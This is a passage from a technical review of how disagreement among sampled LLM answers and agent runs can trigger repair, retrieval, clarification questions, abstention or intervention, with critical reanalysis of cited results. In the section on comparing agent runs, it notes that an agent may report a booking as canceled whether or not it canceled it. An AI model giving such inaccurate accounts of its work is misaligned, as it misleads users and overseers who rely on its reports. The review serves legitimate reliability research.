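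A system can also use the extra computation to repair an answer with the same model. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts included mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions about format. When all five answers agreed, 9.5% of the final answers were wrong. When any differed, 61.6% were wrong.

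The system then asked the model to reason step by step on prompts with unstable answers, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Doing this for every prompt gave 100% accuracy, but doing it only for the unstable ones used 22.5% fewer tokens.

These repair results need caution. The final answers included 40 consistent errors among 520, or 7.7%, so an accuracy of 92.3% means the repair corrected every unstable error without making any right answer wrong. A perfect score after repairing everything is even harder to believe, since GPT-4o-mini originally got only 60% of the multiple-choice questions right. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step prompt may account for part of the gain, because the original answers didn't use it.

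The saving in tokens also depends on what the comparison includes. A system that repairs every answer doesn't need five samples to find the unstable ones. If the reported total for repairing everything includes those samples, and repairs are about the same length on all prompts, removing the samples would reduce the total from about 950,000 tokens to 260,000, compared with about 740,000 for repairing only unstable answers. If a model benefits from step-by-step reasoning on most questions, using it every time may take fewer tokens than sampling first to decide when to use it.

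No rule based on instability would have triggered a repair for the 40 consistent errors. Comparing answers from different small models can catch some consistent errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) accepts an answer if two models agree and consults a panel of four if they don't. This method matched the accuracy of always using the full panel, at an average cost close to that of two models. At the same average cost, repeated samples from one model did much worse on competition mathematics because they shared that model's errors.

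In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) took one answer from each of several small models and measured how well the answers agreed, using methods such as embedding similarity and word overlap. If the answers were too dissimilar, the system sent the question to Llama 3.1 70B. On questions about passages, the best combination was 84.3% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the larger model alone, and used 40% as much computation.

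On TriviaQA, the best combination reached 75.0%, compared with 77.6% for a cascade using one small model's token probabilities and 80.7% for the larger model. Soiffer and colleagues attribute the combination's lower score to short answers and weak small models, which disagreed so often that disagreement was a poor guide to when to escalate. Their cascade was faster than the larger model only because the small models ran at the same time, so much of that advantage would disappear on a device that has to run them one after another.

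## Triggering retrieval, clarification and stopping in agents

A larger model doesn't help when it lacks the same fact as the smaller one, as often happened with the obscure subjects in PopQA. A document may still contain the fact, so retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Searching takes time and can bring in irrelevant text, so some systems search only when the model's answers without retrieval disagree. Systems can also use disagreement to decide when to ask the user what they meant, or when to stop an agent partway through a multi-step task.

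### Searching when the answers disagree

*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) tested several retrieval triggers on questions that usually require two facts, such as which of two films had the director who died first. The model was GPT-3, already several years old. It drafts its answer one sentence at a time without searching. The system samples several responses and computes an uncertainty score from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system searches for the missing information and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

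In the table, F1 measures how many words the final answer shares with the reference answer. The model wrote its own search queries in every row except the first.

| Trigger | Questions | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search, with the draft sentence as the query | 25 | 4.60 | 0.552 |
| Always search | 25 | 5.00 | 0.538 |
| Degree score from entailment | 24 | 2.25 | 0.535 |
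| Degree score from word overlap | 24 | 1.46 | 0.593 |
| Eccentricity | 22 | 2.23 | 0.605 |
| Number of semantic clusters | 23 | 2.52 | 0.411 |

The entailment trigger scored nearly as well as constant searching, with fewer than half the searches. But with only 24 questions, a single answer can change the average F1 by 0.04, so the test is too small to show that the two are equally good.

Dhole repeated the test on 75 questions, with three runs per method, but left out the entailment trigger. This time, always searching had the highest F1, 0.581, with 4.6 searches per question. Eccentricity reached 0.561 with 2.2 searches, and word overlap reached 0.524 with 1.9. Luck probably explains part of both triggers' lead in the smaller test. Eccentricity's F1 ranged from 0.525 to 0.594 between runs, so the 0.020 gap between it and always searching is also uncertain.

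Eccentricity saved about 2.4 searches per question, but the system had to sample responses at each of about 3.6 steps. With five samples per step, that would be about 18 model calls to avoid 2.4 searches. Dhole acknowledges that always searching may be preferable when searches take little compute, as they did here with BM25, which matches keywords.

In a larger comparison, also from January 2025, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues tested 35 methods of deciding when to search, including 27 uncertainty scores (*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*). They used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the uncertainty scores, they trained a small classifier on labeled questions to choose between searching once and not searching.

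Four months later, *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and datasets to test triggers that use only the question. One of them needs no sampled answers and instead checks the Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the question, since a model is less likely to know about obscure subjects.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with searches per question in parentheses. The ideal trigger starts a search exactly when the model's answer without retrieval is wrong.

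| Questions | Never search | Always search | Eigenvalue score | Page views | Ideal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 (0.81) | 49.8 (0.92) | 60.8 (0.55) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 (1.00) | 31.2 (1.00) | 36.0 (0.82) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 (0.26) | 63.2 (0.15) | 73.6 (0.36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 (0.98) | 35.6 (0.84) | 50.0 (0.68) |
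| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (0.91) | 41.0 (0.94) | 46.0 (0.71) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.2 (1.00) | 10.0 (0.96) | 16.4 (0.89) |

(Marina and colleagues list 0.10 searches for the eigenvalue score on SQuAD. The earlier paper has 1.00, which fits the two model calls per question that both papers report.)

On average, the eigenvalue trigger was 1.0 percentage point more accurate than always searching and used 17% fewer searches. The page-view trigger was 0.1 points more accurate and used 20% fewer. About 70% of each reduction came from TriviaQA, where the model did better without documents. On the other datasets, both triggers searched for most questions.

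The eigenvalue trigger also takes more computation than reported. Its reported number of model calls is almost exactly 1 plus the number of searches, so it doesn't include the calls needed to sample the answers that the score requires. The page-view trigger makes only one model call per question, so it is probably more efficient unless a search takes far more resources than several model calls. Marina and colleagues found that combining uncertainty scores with features of the question did no better than the best combinations of question features alone.

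The ideal trigger's results also imply how often searching does harm. On TriviaQA, searching corrected wrong answers on 10.0% of the questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on 12.6%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 17.4% and 5.0%. As with escalation to a larger model, correctly predicting that an answer is wrong doesn't establish that searching will correct it.

Methods that can search several times did better on some questions. Rowen, which looks for disagreement between answers in different languages or from different models, reached 44.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 37.4% for searching once for every question. It used about eight searches and at least 33 model calls per question. On SQuAD, it made about seven searches per question but reached only 19.6%, compared with 31.2% for searching once.

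### Asking the user

When a request lacks necessary details, only the user may be able to supply them. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) use disagreement between models to train a model to decide when to ask a clarifying question. They give each request to five different models, group the answers by embedding similarity and compute the entropy of the groups. They label a request as needing clarification if the entropy is 0.45 or more.

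The entropy of five answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if one differs from the other four, and higher for any other split. A threshold of 0.45 therefore flags every request on which the models aren't unanimous. Yang and colleagues chose this threshold so that a single dissenting answer would count as a weak sign of uncertainty.

In a separate check, a reasoning model reads the request and judges whether it omits something necessary for a precise answer. This can catch a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops", to which all the models might give similar general advice without knowing the user's city. Models may also give different answers to a request that needs no clarification. If the entropy rule and the check conflict, another model decides. This happened for 52% of the training requests, so that model had a large influence on the labels.

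For requests that need clarification, the system writes three candidate questions and simulates a user's reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each reply added, and the system keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Labeling one request this way can take 25 model calls, but this happens only during training. The finished model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, uses one call to decide whether to ask and doesn't compute entropy.

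The table shows how often models trained on different labels correctly decided whether to ask for clarification. The last row is calculated from the share of requests in each test set that need it.

| Method | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Trained on entropy labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained on missing-information labels only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
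| Trained on combined labels | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Combined labels plus reinforcement learning | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Always ask | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |

Combining the entropy rule with the missing-information check worked better than either alone on all three test sets. On CLAMBER, where half the requests need clarification, training on one kind of label left the model at about chance. Nearly all the requests in IN3 need clarification, so the high accuracy there is less impressive. A system that always asks would have got one more request right than the final model did.

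Yang and colleagues used five different models because repeated answers from a single model often agree even when a request is unclear. On IN3, repeated sampling from one model flagged only 34% of requests, compared with 73% for the five models. This fits the earlier finding that a model usually picks one interpretation of an ambiguous question and keeps to it. On the other two test sets, the five models flagged too many requests: 78% when 62% needed clarification, and 61% when 50% did. These percentages don't show whether either method flagged the right requests.

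### Why disagreement can't choose between searching and asking

Suppose one user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and five sampled answers give 1889 three times, 1887 once and 1899 once. Another user asks when "the tower" opened, and five sampled answers give 1889 three times, 1894 once and 1958 once, the years the Eiffel Tower, Blackpool Tower and Tokyo Tower opened. Both sets split three, one and one, so both have a semantic entropy of 0.95.

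The two questions need different responses. A search can settle when the Eiffel Tower opened, but asking the user won't help because they don't know the date. For the other question, a search can confirm all three dates but not which tower the user means. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that ambiguity calls for clarification and missing knowledge for retrieval, so an agent can't choose the right response from a single number.

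Models also have difficulty making the choice when asked directly. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 650 cases in which a model fails for one of three reasons. If the model lacks a document, it should search. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user. If it can't work out the answer from the information it has, it should reason step by step.

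The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy in 55% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for Llama 3 70B. Always diagnosing ambiguity would have been right in 38%. The models diagnosed ambiguity far too often. GPT-4o recognized 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the best yoga class in New York when the model has been given a document about classes in London. The model might ask whether the user meant London, but the question is clear and the system should search again.

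To choose better between asking the user, searching and reasoning, Liu and colleagues have the model write a follow-up question and then test whether that question has more than one reasonable answer. They supply a possible answer and ask the model for a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city are you referring to?" and the supplied answer is New York, the model can easily offer London, so the system should ask the user. If the follow-up asks for a fact, the model tends to repeat the supplied answer because it lacks the knowledge to give another, so the system should search. If the follow-up restates the original question, the model should reason through the problem.

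Combined with simpler judgments of the follow-up question, this test raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61% and Llama 3 70B's from 41% to 55%. The system would still choose the wrong remedy in about four in ten cases. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### What to compare across an agent's runs

An agent's work on a task is a series of actions and their results, usually followed by a final message. When an agent attempts a task several times, a system can compare the final messages, the actions or the complete records.

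NLI can compare an agent's final messages in the same way as single answers. But identical messages can come from runs with different outcomes, because an agent may write "Your booking is canceled" whether or not it canceled the booking.

Comparing actions avoids relying on the agent's own account. One score divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run looks up a booking, checks the fare rules and cancels the booking, while another only looks it up and cancels it, they share two of three action types, for a score of 0.67. The score ignores order, repetition and details, so canceling the wrong booking counts the same as canceling the right one. Other scores include how often each action occurs or the order of the actions.

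A language model can compare the complete records of two runs and judge whether they reached the same result. This allows for different routes to the same outcome, but its reliability depends on the model used as the judge.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested all three approaches with five models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks in four sets. Three sets simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and the fourth contains other tool-use tasks. Each agent attempted each task once at temperature 0 and three more times at temperature 0.7. The scores were judged on how well they predicted whether the temperature 0 run succeeded.

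| Signal | Extra runs per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final messages (NLI) | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of complete records (language model judge) | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Agent's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

Uncertainty scores designed for single answers therefore work inconsistently for agents. Agreement between final messages, the most direct adaptation, did worst on average. It worked well for one model on airline tasks but was no better than chance for several models on telecom tasks. The agent's own assessment needs one extra model call and did about as well as comparing three additional runs.

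Action agreement's lead over complete records is not reliable. The averages use the best score of each type for each combination of model and task set, which favors actions because there were four action scores to choose from and only one for complete records. The data are also limited, since fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome (success or failure) in eight of the 20 combinations.

Agents also make consistent errors. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and agreement between complete records of its runs predicted success worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.342. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, so agreement often meant that the agent had failed the same way twice.

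Most of the useful information seems to come from complete runs. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588. Two runs that begin the same way can diverge later, and comparing single actions misses this. But the simulated customer also responds differently in each run, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from the customer rather than the agent.

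A system could instead multiply its confidence estimates for each step, but Lin and colleagues show that the product can be wrong even when each estimate is calibrated. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two steps half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated at both. The product is 0.25. But if both steps depend on the same guess about which file is correct, they succeed or fail together, and the real chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one step succeeds only when the other fails, the chance is zero. In tests of four models with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

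### An agent that abstains

In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) built an agent that summarizes biomedical databases and abstains when its runs differ too much. A user might ask which genes are associated with survival in a type of cancer. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-14B, runs five times, each time selecting tables, querying them and writing a summary.

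The system first measures whether the runs used the same tables. If a share p of the runs used a table, that table's uncertainty is

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

A table's uncertainty is 0 when all the runs used it and 1 when half did. The overall score is the average uncertainty of all tables used in at least one run. Suppose all five runs used a survival table, three used a gene table and one used a protein table. Their uncertainties are 0, 0.97 and 0.72, and the average is 0.56.

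The formula can give a lower uncertainty score when runs disagree more by spreading across more choices. If three of five runs use only table A and the other two use only table B, the score is 0.97. If each of the five runs uses a different table, every table has p = 0.2 and the score is 0.72.

The system also measures whether the summaries conflict. One run might report that high activity of certain genes is associated with shorter survival, while another reports no association. Stoisser and colleagues use CoCoA for this comparison, which needs token probabilities, so a user who sees only text would need another score. If the sum of the two scores is too high, the agent abstains. Otherwise it returns the summary with the highest token confidence.

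They tested the agent on 20 tasks for each of two databases, and a language model checked every claim in the summaries. The table shows the share of correct claims.

| Version of the agent | Public cancer database | Internal company database |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 60% |
| After training, without filtering | 82% | 84% |
| After training, with filtering | 94% | 90% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. Abstaining does not account for all of the rest, because filtering also selects the most confident of five summaries, which could improve accuracy even if the agent never abstained.

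On the internal database, the agent answered 70% of tasks at the standard threshold. If abstaining alone caused the rise from 84% to 90%, and the summaries had equal numbers of claims, about 70% of the claims in the withheld summaries would have been correct. A researcher might prefer to see those summaries with a warning.

In the method as described, a higher threshold should make the agent abstain less, but the agent answered 95% of tasks at a threshold of 0.2 and only 40% at 0.8. The threshold may work in the opposite direction from the description. The results are also uncertain because the automatic checker's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with human judgments on 40 queries.

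### Acting on the expected benefit

Even a perfectly calibrated chance of failure doesn't tell a system whether to interrupt an agent. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) argues that the decision should depend on how much the intervention would improve the outcome:

A(h) = Q(intervene, h) − Q(continue, h),

where h is the history of the run so far and Q is the expected value of the outcome after each choice. The system should intervene when A is positive, provided that Q already includes the cost of intervening. If several interventions are possible, such as searching, asking and stopping, it should choose the one with the highest Q.

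*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simpler rule for interventions that can either rescue or disrupt a run. Let p be the chance that the agent would fail if left alone, r the chance that the intervention rescues a run that would have failed, and d the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. The expected change in the success rate is

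pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d).

Suppose a second model can comment while an agent works on a long programming task or books a flight. The agent is likely to fail at the programming task, but the comments rarely help and often distract it. It is less likely to fail at the booking, where a reminder to check the date corrects most errors.

| Per 100 runs | Programming task | Flight booking |
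|---|---|---|
| Would fail without help | 60 | 30 |
| Chance of rescuing a failing run (r) | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of ruining a successful run (d) | 20% | 5% |
| Runs rescued | 6 | 18 |
| Runs ruined | 8 | 3.5 |
| Net gain | −2 | 14.5 |

The programming task is twice as likely to fail as the booking, but intervening on it makes the results worse. Intervening improves the results only when the chance of failure is above 67% for the programming task and about 8% for the booking. A gate that intervened whenever the risk exceeded 50% would wrongly intervene on the programming task and wrongly let the booking proceed.

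Retrieval can help less on a set of questions that a model gets wrong more often. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 89% of MuSiQue questions and 71% of HotpotQA questions, but always searching reduced its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on MuSiQue and raised it by 12.4 points on HotpotQA.

As with declining to answer, the decision depends on how harmful a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. The same chance of error can therefore justify a check before sending the email but not before opening the file.

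Disagreement between runs is at most evidence about p. It can't be used to estimate r, d or how bad a failure would be, because those depend on the intervention and the task. A developer has to measure them by intervening in some runs and not in comparable ones.

### From benchmark trials to deployed systems

The trials differ in how closely they test a working gate. The retrieval studies did act on the scores, and measured the accuracy of the final answers and the number of searches. But they used older models and a fixed collection of documents, so they don't show whether current models with better search tools would gain more or less.

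Yang and colleagues tested whether a model asks for clarification at the right time and whether its question is useful. They also had people compare its responses with those of other models. They did not test whether users in real conversations would answer the questions and get better results, or become annoyed and leave. Liu and colleagues evaluated answers after clarification, but used GPT-4o to simulate the user.

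Bouchard and Chauhan computed their scores only after the runs had ended. They found that disagreement can help identify failed runs, but they didn't test whether stopping an agent or asking for help during a run would prevent failures. Repeating a run is also harder outside a benchmark. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't safely do so four times, so a developer would need a copy of the system in which actions have no real effects. Stoisser and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because their agent only reads databases and writes summaries.

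Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, note that controlling a system as it runs requires stable thresholds as well as a useful ranking. If a model update raises all the uncertainty scores, a gate with a fixed threshold might interrupt far more runs.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* recommends running a small pilot before deployment to estimate the rates of rescue and disruption. It found that comments from a critic model raised success by only about 1 to 3 percentage points, even under favorable conditions. A small pilot can reveal serious harm, but it can't confirm such a small gain. If about 60% of runs succeed and a developer randomly assigns 100 runs to use the critic and 100 to go without it, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Each group would need about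 2,100 runs for a 3-point gain to be twice the standard error.
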